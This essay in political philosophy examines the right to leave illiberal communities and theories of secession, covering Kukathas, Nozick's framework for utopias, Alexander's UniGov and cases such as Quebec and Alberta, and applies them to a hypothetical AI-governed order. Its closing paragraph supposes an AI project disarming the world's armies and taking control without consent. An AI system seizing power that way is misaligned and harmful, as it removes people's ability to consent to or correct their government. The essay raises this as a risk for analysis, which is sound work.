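Baccarini and Perhat test Kukathas's theory on an imaginary woman, Meliha, who, unlike Fatima, hates her life. Her community has no contact with the outside world and gives women no rights except the right to leave. At first Meliha does not know that women live differently elsewhere, so she stays in a way of life that her conscience rejects. Even if she found out and tried to leave, she would probably die on the journey, and if she survived, she would arrive without the skills to support herself in an unfamiliar society. Nobody has coerced her, yet she has never had an acceptable way to leave.

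In the next example, a judge named Meghan convicts a defendant after an intelligence agency has hidden some of the evidence from her. She follows her own best judgment, but the agency really decided the verdict by manipulating her. Someone considering leaving a community therefore needs honest information and the ability to assess it. An AI system that could talk people out of ever wanting to leave would threaten these conditions more than any censor.

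Some people who leave a community are not welcomed elsewhere. Ben-Porath describes the "lost boys" of the Fundamentalist Church, young men who left or whom Jeffs sent away because polygamy required fewer men than women. Many suffered from isolation, unemployment and drug or alcohol problems, and their example may have discouraged other boys from leaving. She calls a bare right of exit "little more than lip service" and proposes that the wider society offer "entrance paths" into work, leisure and civic life, like those it offers to documented immigrants. Kukathas partly agrees, since he too says people who leave must have somewhere to go.

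Together, these cases suggest five conditions for a real right of exit:

1. Nobody uses or threatens force to make the person stay.
2. She knows that alternatives exist and has honest information about them.
3. She has the education and confidence to judge them and choose for herself.
4. She has enough to live on, both during the move and afterwards.
5. Another community will admit her.

Most of these conditions come in degrees, and the first matters a great deal even where others are missing. A 2010 post on the economics website Econlib argues that formal freedom is morally significant for Amish women, who live under strong social pressure in a very patriarchal community but may legally leave. The post considers their situation objectionable, but says it would be a terrible crime if the Amish used threats of violence to keep them. That seems right, though a woman can be far better off than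 a prisoner and still lack a fair chance to leave.

The Amish also have a custom that looks like a deliberate exit option. At 16, young people enter *rumspringa*, a period of a year or more in which the church does not hold them to its rules, and they may try cars, alcohol and rock music before deciding whether to be baptised and join the church. This gives them some knowledge of the outside world, but it does not give them a trade or a family there. In *Consenting Adults?*, Mazie (2005) asks whether rumspringa makes their consent meaningful. He argues that those who favour toleration vastly underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while those who favour autonomy fail to see how much intervention it would take to provide one. He concludes that exit is a deeply flawed test of whether a liberal state should accommodate a minority.

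### Children

A right to leave does not protect a small child, who cannot leave home, judge the alternatives or consent to the community's rules. Kukathas admits that his theory leaves children "at the mercy of their groups" and that practices as bad as female genital mutilation could continue. He accepts this because he does not trust states to decide what is right when members of a society disagree about ethics. Baccarini and Perhat reply that this policy respects only the parents' consciences. The child will one day have a conscience of her own, and by then her parents may have removed most of the ways she could act on it. They also ask why, if powerful members' consciences justify denying others the skills to leave, those consciences would not also justify locking them in.

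Education is the most common point of conflict. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about 14. *The Right to Reasonable Exit and a Religious Education for Moderate Autonomy* proposes that schools should give children a reasonable ability to leave their community if membership becomes too painful, but need not teach them to choose all their beliefs rationally. Ben-Porath thinks that even schooling for autonomy often intrudes too far into a community's life. She would direct most help to adults, who could learn what they need once they decide to leave.

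Her approach suits harms that an adult can repair. A woman of 20 can learn mathematics, and good AI tutors might help her catch up quickly. But it is too late for her to undo a mutilation or the damage from an untreated illness, and a marriage at 14 may leave her with children she will not abandon. Norton, who would tolerate many illiberal groups, supports intervention when an association refuses medical care for a child, and says the state should be able to remove a child whose parents fall below a minimal standard. In the valley, then, an adult could refuse an AI diagnosis for herself, but could refuse one for a seriously ill son only if the valley's human doctors could treat him adequately.

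### What a community cannot supply by itself

A willing community could meet much of the checklist. The valley's council could renounce force, teach its children about life elsewhere, let them visit the city and pay a modest sum to anyone who left. It could also let leavers keep seeing their families, which an outside body could not easily arrange because officials cannot make parents welcome a daughter home.

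However, a community has reasons to stop doing these things. Otsuka concedes that people who are able to leave may do so, or may change the community from within, and that this can threaten its survival. Baccarini and Perhat infer that the leaders of an illiberal community will come to see its support for leavers as a danger to everything they believe in. If they abolish that support, they will be acting on conscience, as Kukathas's theory encourages them to do. This pressure would be strong in the valley, which depends on its members' labour. Somebody outside the community therefore has to check that its members are free from force and have honest information, protect its children from irreversible harm, and provide an income if the community cannot or will not pay one.

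The valley cannot supply the fifth condition, because it has no authority over whether a distant town admits its former members. Sharp argues that the right to emigrate gives people a claim on other states to let them in. Within the order, a common enforcer could make communities honour such a claim. This is a body above many self-governing communities that guarantees a few rules. Kukathas would be wary, because his archipelago is a society that no "single authority" created or controls, and a body strong enough to make every community admit outsiders could also rewrite those communities' rules.

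Sharp imagines that Canada justly annexes the United States and then forbids its citizens to emigrate. Canadians can move around a much larger territory than before, but in one respect the ban seems just as wrong as it would have been in the smaller Canada. A central agency could likewise meet all five conditions for every move between its communities and still let nobody leave its own authority.

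## Could one enforcer protect many self-governing communities?

A common enforcer might guarantee the freedom to leave and let thousands of communities settle almost everything else for themselves. The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of such an arrangement at the end of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). To show how much people differ, he names more than thirty of them, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Moses and Emma Goldman, and he finds it incredible that one kind of society could be best for them all. He therefore describes utopia as "a framework for utopias", in which people can start many kinds of communities, join any that will have them and leave when they like.

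Even someone who thinks a single society is best for everybody has a reason to favour the framework, because nobody knows what that society looks like. Nozick asks readers to picture cavemen planning the best society for all time. Under the framework, people can try different communities, abandon those that work badly and copy those that work well, instead of trusting a plan. They can also return to a rejected idea when circumstances change.

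### A market in imagined worlds

Nozick supports the framework with a thought experiment. Someone imagines a world to live in and fills it with people. Each of them can stay or imagine a better world and move there, and so can the inhabitants of each new world. Many worlds will empty out. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world that they would rather live in. Nozick uses the term "east-berlin" for a world that people are not allowed to leave.

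Under these rules, a tyrant could not keep his subjects, because they could all move to a world just like his but without him. Any smaller group whose members would all do better on their own would also leave, so a stable world contains no such group.

Competition also determines how well people live. A community will admit a newcomer only if its members gain at least as much from her presence as they give up to have her. Suppose several communities would each gain 100 from admitting a certain musician. If one offers her 60, a second can offer 70 and still gain 30, and a third can offer 80. Somebody can always imagine another bidder, so the offers rise until she gets about 100, the full value she adds. Members can share on a different principle, such as equal division, but only if they all accept it, since anyone who disagrees can leave.

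This works out badly for people whose presence others value little. If the musician were worth only 5 to every community, she would get about 5, and full automation could put most workers in her position. Nozick softens the result by noting that people can gain a great deal from living among others while burdening them very little. But gains such as friendship and a normal social life would not pay for food or housing.

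Nozick also forbids anyone imagining a world to describe its people in a way that he knows would make them want above all to be slaves there, since such people would never leave. Real communities are under no such ban, and they can shape what their members want by raising them from childhood. In *The framework for utopia*, Bader points out a related gap in Nozick's argument. The argument counts a community as ideal if its members prefer it to every alternative, however they came to prefer it, so a community could pass the test by brainwashing them.

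### Where the real world differs

Nozick lists four ways real life differs from his model. People cannot create the companions they want, so a community may never find enough members. Communities interfere with one another. Learning about other places and moving there takes time and money. Some communities may also keep their members ignorant of the alternatives so they will stay.

Because of these differences, Nozick would have a central authority stop communities from invading each other, judge disputes they cannot settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. Within those limits a community could be as strict as its members liked. It could restrict which books circulate, and a commune could make equal sharing a condition of membership.

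He saw that this is harder to defend when a community changes its rules after people have settled there. He remarks that the existence of America never made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate. His solution is a contract in which newcomers could insist on compensation if the community later departs from the agreed terms, and they could spend the money on leaving. That helps people who join as adults, but someone born in the community never had a chance to negotiate.

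Bader also argues that a community's stability doesn't show that its members are content if they are being coerced or if moving costs them anything. A state that paid for people's moves might therefore come closer to Nozick's ideal than the minimal state he wanted, which would do little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud.

### What UniGov would do

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander described a more active enforcer in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). In his story, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservative Christians, social-justice activists, strict libertarians and dieters who don't want open boxes of doughnuts at work each start their own.

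Liberal societies let people do as they like unless they harm others, but many choices do indirect harm. A tobacco advertisement, for example, injures nobody directly but leads more people to smoke. Citizens can argue endlessly about which indirect harms justify a ban, and whoever wins imposes the answer on everyone. Alexander's archipelago is meant to solve this problem by letting each community choose its own answer.

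The wizard then sets up a united government, UniGov, with a surprisingly long list of duties:

- It bans war. Every community contributes to one military force, which crushes anyone who tries to invade another community.
- It stops harms that cross borders. If some communities' carbon emissions threaten others, UniGov orders them to stop and sends the military if they refuse.
- It keeps out unwanted information. Each community decides how much contact it has with the rest, and nobody may force more on it.
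- It guarantees the freedom to leave. Anyone can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket to another community. If a community uses even slight coercion to keep her, or threatens her family, UniGov destroys the city.
- It protects children with strict laws on child-rearing. A UniGov representative also teaches every child about the other communities and how to ask to leave.
- It collects taxes, including extra tax from people who use a community's expensive schools for their children and then move away to avoid paying for them.
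- It runs a neutral capital that admits anyone.

The capital guarantees people a place to go, which the valley of farming families could not do for its own members. Kukathas, who wants far less central enforcement, would reject most of the rest of the arrangement.

*Urgent Coordination Problems Require Narrow Mandates*, a 2026 blog post, defends UniGov as a body whose one narrow task is to make every society respect the right of exit. The post compares it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which works to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. It argues that if activists used the IAEA to promote women's rights in Iran, the agency would lose its credibility and Iran might get the bomb. An enforcer that stays out of most disputes can win acceptance from communities that agree on very little.

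That is a good argument for a narrow mandate, but UniGov's mandate is not narrow. Alexander's essay limits the military to stopping invasions, but one paragraph later has it enforcing carbon limits too. The IAEA is also a weak precedent because powerful countries can ignore it, as the blog post concedes. Its members can keep it to its task by refusing to cooperate, but that would not work for communities facing an enforcer that could overrule them all.

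According to the same post, the US federal government outgrew its constitutional limits because Franklin Roosevelt used the Depression as a pretext. Many Americans welcome the resulting programmes. Whether or not they are right, the written limits did not stop the federal government from taking on new work, even with elections, courts and state governments to defend them.

### Who would run it, and who would move?

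By relying on a wizard, Alexander's thought experiment leaves some of the hardest questions unanswered. Critics have asked who would serve in UniGov's army, who would command it, and who would choose the teachers and write their lessons. Alexander imagines that the inhabitants are intensely patriotic about the archipelago and mostly happy to pay its taxes, but he gives them no vote in its government. Nozick sets aside the question of how to control a central authority, saying that he has nothing special to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances.

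In the archipelago's defense, a simplified model can clarify a choice without being a plan. Alexander calls it a pure case for comparison and doubts that it is a practical solution to real problems. But an AI-governed order could build something much like UniGov, and then the missing details would matter a great deal. AI systems could serve as its soldiers, inspectors and teachers, which would settle who fills those posts but also remove the people who might have refused a bad order.

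A second group of criticisms concerns size. If leaving is free, any quarrel may split a community, and losing a few members can end a small one. Larger groups are more durable and have other advantages, such as specialists, shared technology and a common language. People may put up with rules they hate to keep these benefits. Nozick noticed an extreme version. Suppose a community of *n* people produces *n*² in total and shares it equally. Each member then gets 100 in a community of 100 and 1,000 in a community of 1,000. Everyone has a reason to keep moving to a larger community, and the small ones disappear without anybody forcing them to close.

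For that reason people often do better by changing a large institution than by leaving it. Same-sex couples, for example, campaigned for access to civil marriage, with its legal benefits and social standing, rather than trying to build a separate institution. A large empire can let people move easily between local communities while giving them very little say over its common rules. Under UniGov, a mother who disliked her village could move to another, but if she disliked the lessons that UniGov gave her children, she would need a say in them, which the design does not provide.

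Alexander also doubts that many people would move. Americans can choose among fifty states, and Canada is nearby, yet few relocate for political reasons. They have homes, jobs, friends and relatives where they are, and free tickets would not change that.

### The body that nobody can leave

*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), a survey of hopeful proposals for life after AGI, identifies a problem in every scheme of this kind. Each needs a "non-exitable enforcement layer", meaning an enforcer that no one can leave. If the valley's council refuses to let a family go, some higher body must be able to overrule the council. If the family wanted to leave that body as well, they would need a still higher one to overrule it, and they could not leave that one. The same is true however many levels the designers add.

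Dividing power at the top would help only if each part were independent enough to protect people from the others, and the order would then no longer be a singleton.

Bader makes much the same point about Nozick's framework, which lets people choose their community but not the framework itself. He quotes the objection that, from the communities' point of view, the minimal state is "forcing its ideals on them", and he accepts that every framework does this to people who would prefer a different one. His defence is that everyone's wishes about their own community can be satisfied at once, which isn't possible for their wishes about how everyone else should live. For example, a community that wants to conquer its neighbours can still live by its own rules at home.

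Advanced AI makes the enforcer more dangerous. An enforcer has to be stronger than the strongest community, so if some communities acquire very powerful AI, it will need even more powerful AI to restrain them. It would then be far stronger than a place like the valley. According to the survey, the enforcer might also have to decide which digital minds people may create, because a designer could make minds that never wanted to leave.

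The framework's rules also need protection. A right to leave that a simple majority could repeal would give an unpopular minority little protection, but if nobody could ever amend the rules, an early mistake would become permanent. The survey suggests rules that, like some constitutions, people can change only with broad consent, but it warns that a rule can become so hard to change that it is effectively locked in. Nozick would fix the principle that membership is voluntary and leave the details open to revision.

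### Do liberal states already have this structure?

According to the survey, the problem is probably not fatal, because classical liberalism handles it through the state. A Catholic in France can leave the Church, and French courts will protect her if anyone tries to stop her. She can't leave those courts' jurisdiction while she lives in France, but few people would say this makes her freedom to leave the Church worthless.

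This part of the reply does not depend on other countries. French judges could protect her just as well if France were the only state on Earth, because the French police restrain the Church. Voters, a free press and independent courts can in turn restrain the judges and the police, and none of these needs a foreign government to work. As long as an enforcer does its job, people can leave their communities safely even if no rival state exists.

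Other states matter most when the enforcer itself is the danger. Before the American Civil War, people who escaped slavery in the South could find some safety in the free states of the North. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 used federal power to recapture them and required northern officials to help. When courts in Wisconsin tried to free a man who had helped a fugitive, the US Supreme Court overruled them. The common enforcer had closed internal exit to people fleeing slavery, and thousands went on to Canada, where American law did not apply.

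Congress repealed the Act in 1864 and the country abolished slavery the next year, but it took a civil war, and a family on the run in 1850 could not wait that long. If the United States had governed the whole continent, that family would have had nowhere to go.

So the comparison with liberal states is reassuring about churches, valleys and city councils, but much less so about the enforcer. Emigration now gives people some protection when a state fails them. A unified order would leave them nowhere else to go, so it would have to rely entirely on internal controls. Whether those controls could be strong enough depends on how far a decisive power can bind itself.

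### Four futures for many cultures

An honest enforcer would still face a problem among the communities themselves. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia*, revisits Nozick's framework for a world with AGI and sorts its possible futures by two variables. "Cultural integrity" means how well a community keeps its own values and passes them on to children and newcomers. "Membrane permeability" means how easily people and ideas cross its borders. Crossing the two gives four outcomes:

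| | Open borders | Closed borders |
|---|---|---|
| **Cultures sustain themselves** | *Meta-utopian uplift*: many distinct communities last, and people and ideas move among them | *Meta-dystopian enclosure*: many distinct communities last, but nobody can leave |
| **Cultures do not sustain themselves** | *Monocultural takeover*: one culture spreads everywhere | *Cultural collapse*: communities lose their identities, and no outside influence revives them |

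Today's world is somewhere in the middle, with competing cultures and partly open borders. Ramsahoye describes several ways one culture could take over. A state with the best AI might impose its culture by force or by propaganda tailored to each person. One set of ideas might also displace all others without anyone planning it, or people everywhere might freely adopt the same vision of a good life. In that last case, nobody would have violated anyone's right to leave, but people would no longer have a different culture to move to.

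The typology organises possibilities but gives little indication of how likely each one is. Some of its historical support is weak. Ramsahoye illustrates cultural collapse with the "Dark Ages" of medieval Europe, a label that many historians reject. The two variables also affect each other, since an open border can weaken a culture that would have lasted behind a closed one.

Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote one part of the article, describes a "symmetry problem". A community can protect itself from absorption by closing its borders and filtering what its members see and hear. The same barriers trap the members, silence dissent and shut out moral lessons from elsewhere. If the enforcer removes the barriers, it frees the members but exposes the community to takeover. Even without orders from a central authority, communities may close their borders one after another to defend themselves against a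 few neighbours with very persuasive AI.

Aggarwal's proposed solution is to make the defence selective, so that it stops a hostile takeover without stopping everything else. He leaves open whether this can be done, and says it depends on whether defence can outpace attack in the contest to influence minds.

In Alexander's design, UniGov enforces each community's right to shut out information, but it also overrides that right by sending in a teacher to tell the children about the outside world.

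### A doctor asks to leave the valley

Suppose AI-made entertainment and companions from the city have drawn away a third of the valley's young people in ten years. The council responds with a filter that blocks all outside messages, films and news. Without the filter, the valley might not last another generation. Ruth, 26, is one of the two doctors in the valley's clinic, and she wants to leave. The families paid for her training, and they will not accept an AI diagnosis.

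She has to know that she can. UniGov's class told her so when she was 12, but her picture of the outside world is now 14 years out of date, and her parents may have taught her that the class was lies. Nozick would not let an enforcer impose information on adults who are choosing a community. UniGov could still keep an up-to-date library in its embassy for anyone who wanted to visit. The library would let some information past the community's filter, though much less than an open network would.

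She also has to ask in private. If her request travelled over the valley's network, the council could read it and pressure her before anyone answered. An embassy she can walk to is safer, as long as people also visit it for ordinary reasons and nobody can tell why she went.

Next, the enforcer must decide whether it counts as coercion when Ruth's mother weeps and the council says that nobody will speak to Ruth again. Alexander's UniGov would destroy a city for the slightest coercion, and that threat could easily backfire. Ruth does not want soldiers to burn down her parents' home, so if the council threatened her, she might keep quiet about it. She could bear to report the council if the penalty were a fine or the removal of the officials responsible. Ramsahoye also prefers targeted, non-violent intervention against communities that suppress their members' freedom.

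The valley also has a claim on her. Suppose she signed an agreement to practise there for ten years in return for her training. On Bader's reading, Nozick's theory of rights permits the valley to hold her to it, by force if necessary. But Nozick's argument for the framework supports letting her leave, because she no longer thinks the valley is the best place for her. Keeping her would restrict her freedom, though it might let several hundred people go on living in a community they love. A debt would be better than forced service. The enforcer could pay the valley for her training, recover a reasonable part of the money from her later wages, and help recruit another human doctor.

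After leaving the valley, Ruth writes to her younger sister. If the filter blocks her letters, she loses her family, and everyone still in the valley learns that they would lose theirs by leaving. If it lets them through, her descriptions of the city may tempt others to follow. A selective filter like the one Aggarwal has in mind would block mass-produced persuasion but let through letters between relatives. It would also need to detect a letter that Ruth's AI assistant had written to be irresistible.

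If the council operates that filter, it can classify every letter from a former member as propaganda. If the enforcer does, it controls everything people in the valley hear about the world, including any news of the enforcer's own misconduct. It is probably safer to let the council run the filter and have the enforcer guarantee three openings in it: the children's class, the embassy and family letters. The enforcer could check samples of blocked mail without deciding what else gets through.

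The valley's families may not want even those three openings. Most of them might vote to close the embassy and send the teacher home. UniGov would then offer any family free travel out, or a ship to an uninhabited island, but it would not let the valley secede.

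## When may a whole community secede?

If Ruth leaves the valley, it loses a doctor, but like any emigrant she takes only herself and what she owns. If the valley secedes, the order loses the land, the river and the road beside it, and any family that voted against independence gets a new government without having moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Secession* stresses that secession takes part of the territory that an existing state claims. Defenders of secession therefore have to explain why the people who leave should get the land as well.

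The explanation matters less when both sides agree, as when Norway left Sweden peacefully in 1905. Philosophers mostly argue about unilateral secession, in which a group leaves without the state's consent or any constitutional procedure. They take a right to secede to impose a duty on the state and everyone else not to interfere. Without that right, a group might still do nothing wrong by trying to leave, but the state might also do nothing wrong by trying to stop it. Hardly anyone thinks the duty not to interfere holds whatever the consequences, since some secessions start wars.

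### A remedy for serious injustice

The philosopher Allen Buchanan (not the economist James Buchanan, who modelled secession as a limit on taxation) compares secession to revolution. On his view, a reasonably just state has a valid claim to its territory because it provides justice there, and it loses the claim only by failing badly. He allows secession only as a last resort against three such failures: large-scale violation of basic human rights, such as genocide; unjust annexation, like the Soviet seizure of the Baltic states; and persistent violation of an agreement on self-government, as when Slobodan Milošević destroyed Kosovo's autonomy in 1989.

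Under this rule, a government that wants to keep its territory has a reason to treat people justly, and one that already does need not fear a breakaway. Critics reply that most independence movements want self-government for its own sake. Buchanan's defenders answer that his theory covers only unilateral secession, so a nation with no grievance can still negotiate independence or seek autonomy within the state. Michel Seymour, in *Secession as a remedial right* (2007), accepts Buchanan's limit on unilateral secession but adds that nations have a right to self-determination even when nobody has wronged them.

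That answer fails a group whose government refuses to negotiate but otherwise behaves well. Sweden would have been unreasonable to make the Norwegians prove grave injustice first, because their departure endangered almost nobody. By contrast, anyone who knew the region's history could have expected bloodshed when Croatia seceded from Yugoslavia in the early 1990s, because Serbs in Croatia remembered massacres during the Second World War and the new government made no commitment to minority rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Buchanan's strict test suits dangerous cases and a more permissive one suits safe cases. That seems right, and it means that a group's right to secede depends partly on whether anyone can keep the peace.

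### Any group that can run a state

*Choice Theories of Secession*, by Speetzen and Wellman, describes the main alternative, which allows some groups to secede at their own discretion, even if they have never suffered injustice. The philosopher Harry Beran bases one version on consent. He argues that if people are entitled to govern themselves, only their own consent can make them members of an association, including a state, so a majority that wants to leave should normally be free to go. Webb (2006), in *Is There a Liberal Right to Secede from a Liberal State?*, objects that many duties do not depend on consent. A father cannot end his duties to his child by withdrawing his consent, and citizens may have duties of this kind to a just state.

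Christopher Wellman, who also thinks consent is too weak a foundation, starts from the common intuition that it would be wrong for one country to annex another even if it governed the inhabitants well and did not exploit them. He infers that groups have a claim to govern themselves that good government by outsiders cannot satisfy. He would let a group secede if a majority in its territory votes to leave, the group is willing and able to run a functioning state, and the state left behind can still function. In his view, a state's claim to land comes from doing a necessary job there. The claim lapses once the residents can do the job themselves and the old state can manage without them, much as parents lose authority over a child who has grown up.

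Webb thinks the argument is circular, since people probably object to annexation only because they already value self-determination. He also asks what liberal reason anyone could have to leave a state that respects everyone's rights equally, and whether a group may leave such a state to found a theocracy. Wellman would not allow secession if the new state would be less just. That restriction would rule out many real independence movements. Without it, choice theorists would give Kukathas's illiberal islands full sovereignty, and the freedom to leave might be the only liberal right their citizens kept.

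Rich regions might also use such a right to stop supporting poor ones. Wellman compares this to a divorce in which a wealthy husband may leave his poorer wife but may have to keep supporting her. A rich region could likewise owe payments after independence. These would be harder to enforce than the husband's, because a court can take money from his wages but no international body can make a new state keep paying.

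Frequent threats to leave could also damage democracy. Suppose a federation votes 70 to 30 for a tax on oil, and the region that produces most of the oil says it will secede unless the others drop the tax. If the others need the region too much to let it leave, the losing minority can veto the tax. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded from cases like this, and from Hirschman's argument that people press less for change when they can easily leave, that a democratic constitution should not include a right to secede. Buchanan replied that lawmakers could require large majorities and waiting periods, as they do for constitutional amendments, so that a region could leave but could not credibly threaten to do so every year.

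Buchanan raises another worry about choice theories in *Theories of Secession* (1997). If any region with a majority for independence may leave, a government that wants to keep the country whole has a reason to refuse regional self-government, since a regional parliament, police force and tax office are what a region needs to pass Wellman's test. Britain gave Scotland a parliament in 1999, and in 2014 Scotland held a referendum on independence, which about 55% of voters rejected. A choice theorist can reply that denying people self-government also makes them want to leave, so a sensible government might grant it anyway, though other governments could still keep their regions too weak to qualify.

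### A right for nations

On a third view, the right belongs to nations or peoples, not to every majority that happens to live in the same place. The philosopher David Miller argues that a nation may need a state to protect its character and to let its members meet their special obligations to one another. He also thinks well-off people will share their wealth more willingly with those they regard as fellow nationals. John Stuart Mill similarly doubted that democracy could flourish where citizens lacked common sympathies. Canada and Belgium are evidence against Mill, though both have had strong independence movements. Miller concludes only that nations have a "strong claim" to statehood, which other considerations can outweigh.

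The main problem with this view is that nations rarely live in separate blocks of land. Almost every state contains several, often with claims to the same places, so promising each nation a state could encourage people to drive out their neighbours. The view's defenders answer that many nations would not use the right, and that some could settle for autonomy. But they then need to say when a nation's claim should prevail, and so far they have not. The philosopher Matthew Lister argues that some leading theories of secession would make population transfers almost inevitable in practice, although the theorists do not support forcing anyone to move.

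The valley's families fit better into the category of permanent minority, which philosophers have only begun to study, because they are not obviously a nation and the central agency may never have mistreated them. Losers in a democracy can usually hope to win next time, but a few hundred families who reject AI in a world that depends on it will lose every vote on the subject for as long as they live. The philosopher Anna Stilz thinks such lasting alienation calls for a change in institutions, but that without injustice it will usually justify more autonomy, not independence.

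### A district that votes to stay

Suppose a region of 100,000 voters votes 60 to 40 in a referendum to leave, but one of its districts votes 80 to 20 to stay.

| | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| The district | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| The rest of the region | 56,000 | 24,000 |
| **Whole region** | **60,000** | **40,000** |

If the whole region stays, 60,000 voters live under a government they wanted to leave. If it all leaves, 40,000 live under one they did not want. If the district stays and the rest leaves, only 28,000 live under a government they did not want, including 24,000 outside the district who wanted to stay and 4,000 inside it who wanted to leave.

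Beran would let the district stay in the old state. He requires a group that secedes to give groups within it the same freedom, so the region's leaders could not rely on a majority vote and then ignore one in the district. Wellman's principles would also let the district stay, provided that the rest of the region could run a state without it. If the district contains the only port, the region might have to pay to use it or give up independence. The district has less to prove than the region, because the old state already governs it.

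Buchanan would first ask whether the state has seriously wronged anyone. If it has not, a 60% vote does not give the region a right to leave unilaterally, and the district has nothing to escape. If the state has massacred people everywhere in the region except the district, the rest of the region has a strong case for leaving, but it is hard to see why its remedy should include the district's land. If the new state later persecutes the district, the district gains its own right to secede. On the national view, the district could invoke the same principle as the region if its people belong to a different nation. Otherwise, they would probably have to accept the larger majority.

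Secession could then repeat inside the district. Suppose 3,500 of its 4,000 Leave voters live in a town of 5,000 voters. If the town joins the new state, the number of people under an unwanted government falls again, but only from 28,000 to 26,000, and the town might be an enclave with its own border posts. If only the number of unhappy voters mattered, the process would end with every household as its own state. Beran and Wellman would stop it when a group is too small to do a state's work, and Wellman expects most small groups to fail that test. Buchanan would stop it when serious injustice ends, and nationalists would stop it when no remaining nation has a good enough claim.

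None of these stopping points protects everyone. At least some of the 28,000 would need help, such as dual citizenship or compensation for losses under the new state's property laws. Someone must also decide who may vote before the vote is held. Wellman can argue that people living in a place have the strongest claim to decide its future, but citizens elsewhere who could have moved there might think they have some claim too.

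Quebec faced a nested case in 1995, when its voters rejected sovereignty by less than two percentage points. A few days earlier, the Cree people of northern Quebec had held their own referendum, and about 96% voted to remain in Canada. In Policy Magazine's *The Clarity Act*, Stéphane Dion, who soon became the federal minister for relations with the provinces, recalls saying in 1996 that a clear vote to leave would oblige the rest of Canada to negotiate "the division of the territory". On that view, Quebec could not assume it would keep all the territory within its existing border.

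### How secession clauses have worked

A constitution can settle disputes over secession in advance. Buchanan also notes that a new union may need an exit clause to persuade cautious members to join, which could matter if countries ever negotiated an AI-governed order. Such clauses have a mixed record.

Article 72 of the 1977 Soviet constitution let each of the fifteen republics secede freely, but no law set out how. The Soviet parliament passed one in April 1990, about three weeks after Lithuania declared independence. It required the support of two thirds of all eligible permanent residents, so at 70% turnout, about 95% of voters would have had to choose to leave. A transition of up to five years would follow. In its final year, one tenth of the residents could demand another referendum with the same threshold, and if the vote fell short, the republic would have to stay. Autonomous regions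 inside a departing republic could also choose to stay in the Soviet Union. This seems fair to minorities within the republic, but it also gave Moscow a way to threaten republics with partition.

Lithuania ignored the law, which had placed conditions on a previously unqualified right to secede once a republic tried to use it. Moscow responded with an economic blockade, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Vilnius. The Soviet government recognised the independence of Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia that September, after a failed coup had wrecked its authority. No republic completed the legal procedure before the union collapsed.

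Article 39 of Ethiopia's constitution, in force since 1995, goes further than most constitutions by giving every "nation, nationality and people" an unconditional right to secede. Two thirds of the group's legislative council must approve the demand, and the federal government must then hold a referendum within three years. The referendum needs only a simple majority, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the procedure as requiring two supermajorities. No group has seceded under the article. Eritrea left in 1993, before the constitution took effect, and the leaders of Tigray did not use the procedure during their war with the federal government from 2020 to 2022. Because the federal government must organise the vote and hand over its powers, a hostile government could obstruct secession at either point.

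The Caribbean state of Saint Kitts and Nevis has a secession clause in its constitution that worked as written. It lets Nevis, the smaller island, leave if two thirds of its voters agree in a referendum. In August 1998 about 62% voted for independence, too few for Nevis to leave. The rule let 38% of the voters block independence, but both sides had known it beforehand and accepted the result peacefully.

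Canada's constitution had no secession clause, so the Supreme Court of Canada worked out a procedure from more general principles. When the federal government asked whether Quebec could secede unilaterally, the court held in *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998) that it could not, because secession would require a constitutional amendment. But if a clear majority of Quebecers voted to leave on a clear question, the rest of Canada would have to negotiate in good faith. The talks would involve two legitimate majorities, one in Quebec and one in Canada as a whole, and neither could overrule the other. The court did not guarantee an agreement, and it refused to supervise the negotiations.

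The ruling left open how large a clear majority had to be. Under the Clarity Act of 2000, the federal House of Commons decides whether a province has clearly voted to leave. The country the province wants to leave therefore has an important say in whether the vote counts.

Alberta tested parts of this system in 2025 and 2026. In December 2025 a provincial judge, Colin Feasby, found that the independence proposed in a citizens' petition would contravene Charter and treaty rights (Bankes 2026). According to Global News, Feasby said Alberta could still hold a referendum on separation. He had decided only that the province's petition law did not let citizens start one. The legislature changed that law within days. In May 2026 another judge set aside the approval of a second petition because Alberta should have consulted the First Nations, according to Fasken's *Secession referendum halted* (2026).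 The First Nations' treaties are with the Crown, and most are older than the province.

The premier, Danielle Smith, then asked voters a more cautious question, whether Alberta should remain in Canada or begin the legal process for a binding referendum on separation. On October 19, 2026, 1,556,316 people (74.9%) voted to remain and 520,233 (25.1%) voted for the second referendum, on a turnout of 70.4% (Lavallee-Koenig, *Alberta referendum official results*, 2026). Two of the 87 electoral districts narrowly chose the second referendum. After the defeat, the separatist leader Keith Wilson said that at least a quarter of Albertans felt the province "needs to be treated better" (ABC News, *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity*, 2026). That is close to the bargaining Sunstein feared, though voters with a real complaint would call it voice. Smith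 later said that Alberta would still appeal against the ruling on consultation (Hunt, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*, 2026).

### When the accused is also the judge

According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment in Reference* (1998), an illegal declaration of independence could still succeed in practice if other states recognised it, and they would probably consider how Quebec and Canada had each behaved. A government that bargained in bad faith therefore risked losing support abroad. In a fully unified order, only other communities under the same agency could recognise the valley.

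A single government would make some secessions easier. It could force a rich new jurisdiction to keep paying a poorer one, as Wellman's comparison with divorce requires, and stop the two from going to war. In Buchanan's recent work, the right to secede depends on whether institutions can contain the risks, so an honest central agency could safely let districts leave regions, and valleys leave districts, more freely than states allow today.

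Leaving the agency itself is harder, because the agency would have to apply whichever theory the order adopts. Under Buchanan's theory, it would judge charges of injustice against itself, perhaps with evidence from its own records. It would have a strong motive to find itself innocent, so the incentive that makes the theory attractive would largely disappear. If one AI project had created the agency by disarming the world's armies and taking control without consent, most countries could plausibly claim unjust annexation, and the agency would have to decide whether their claims had expired.

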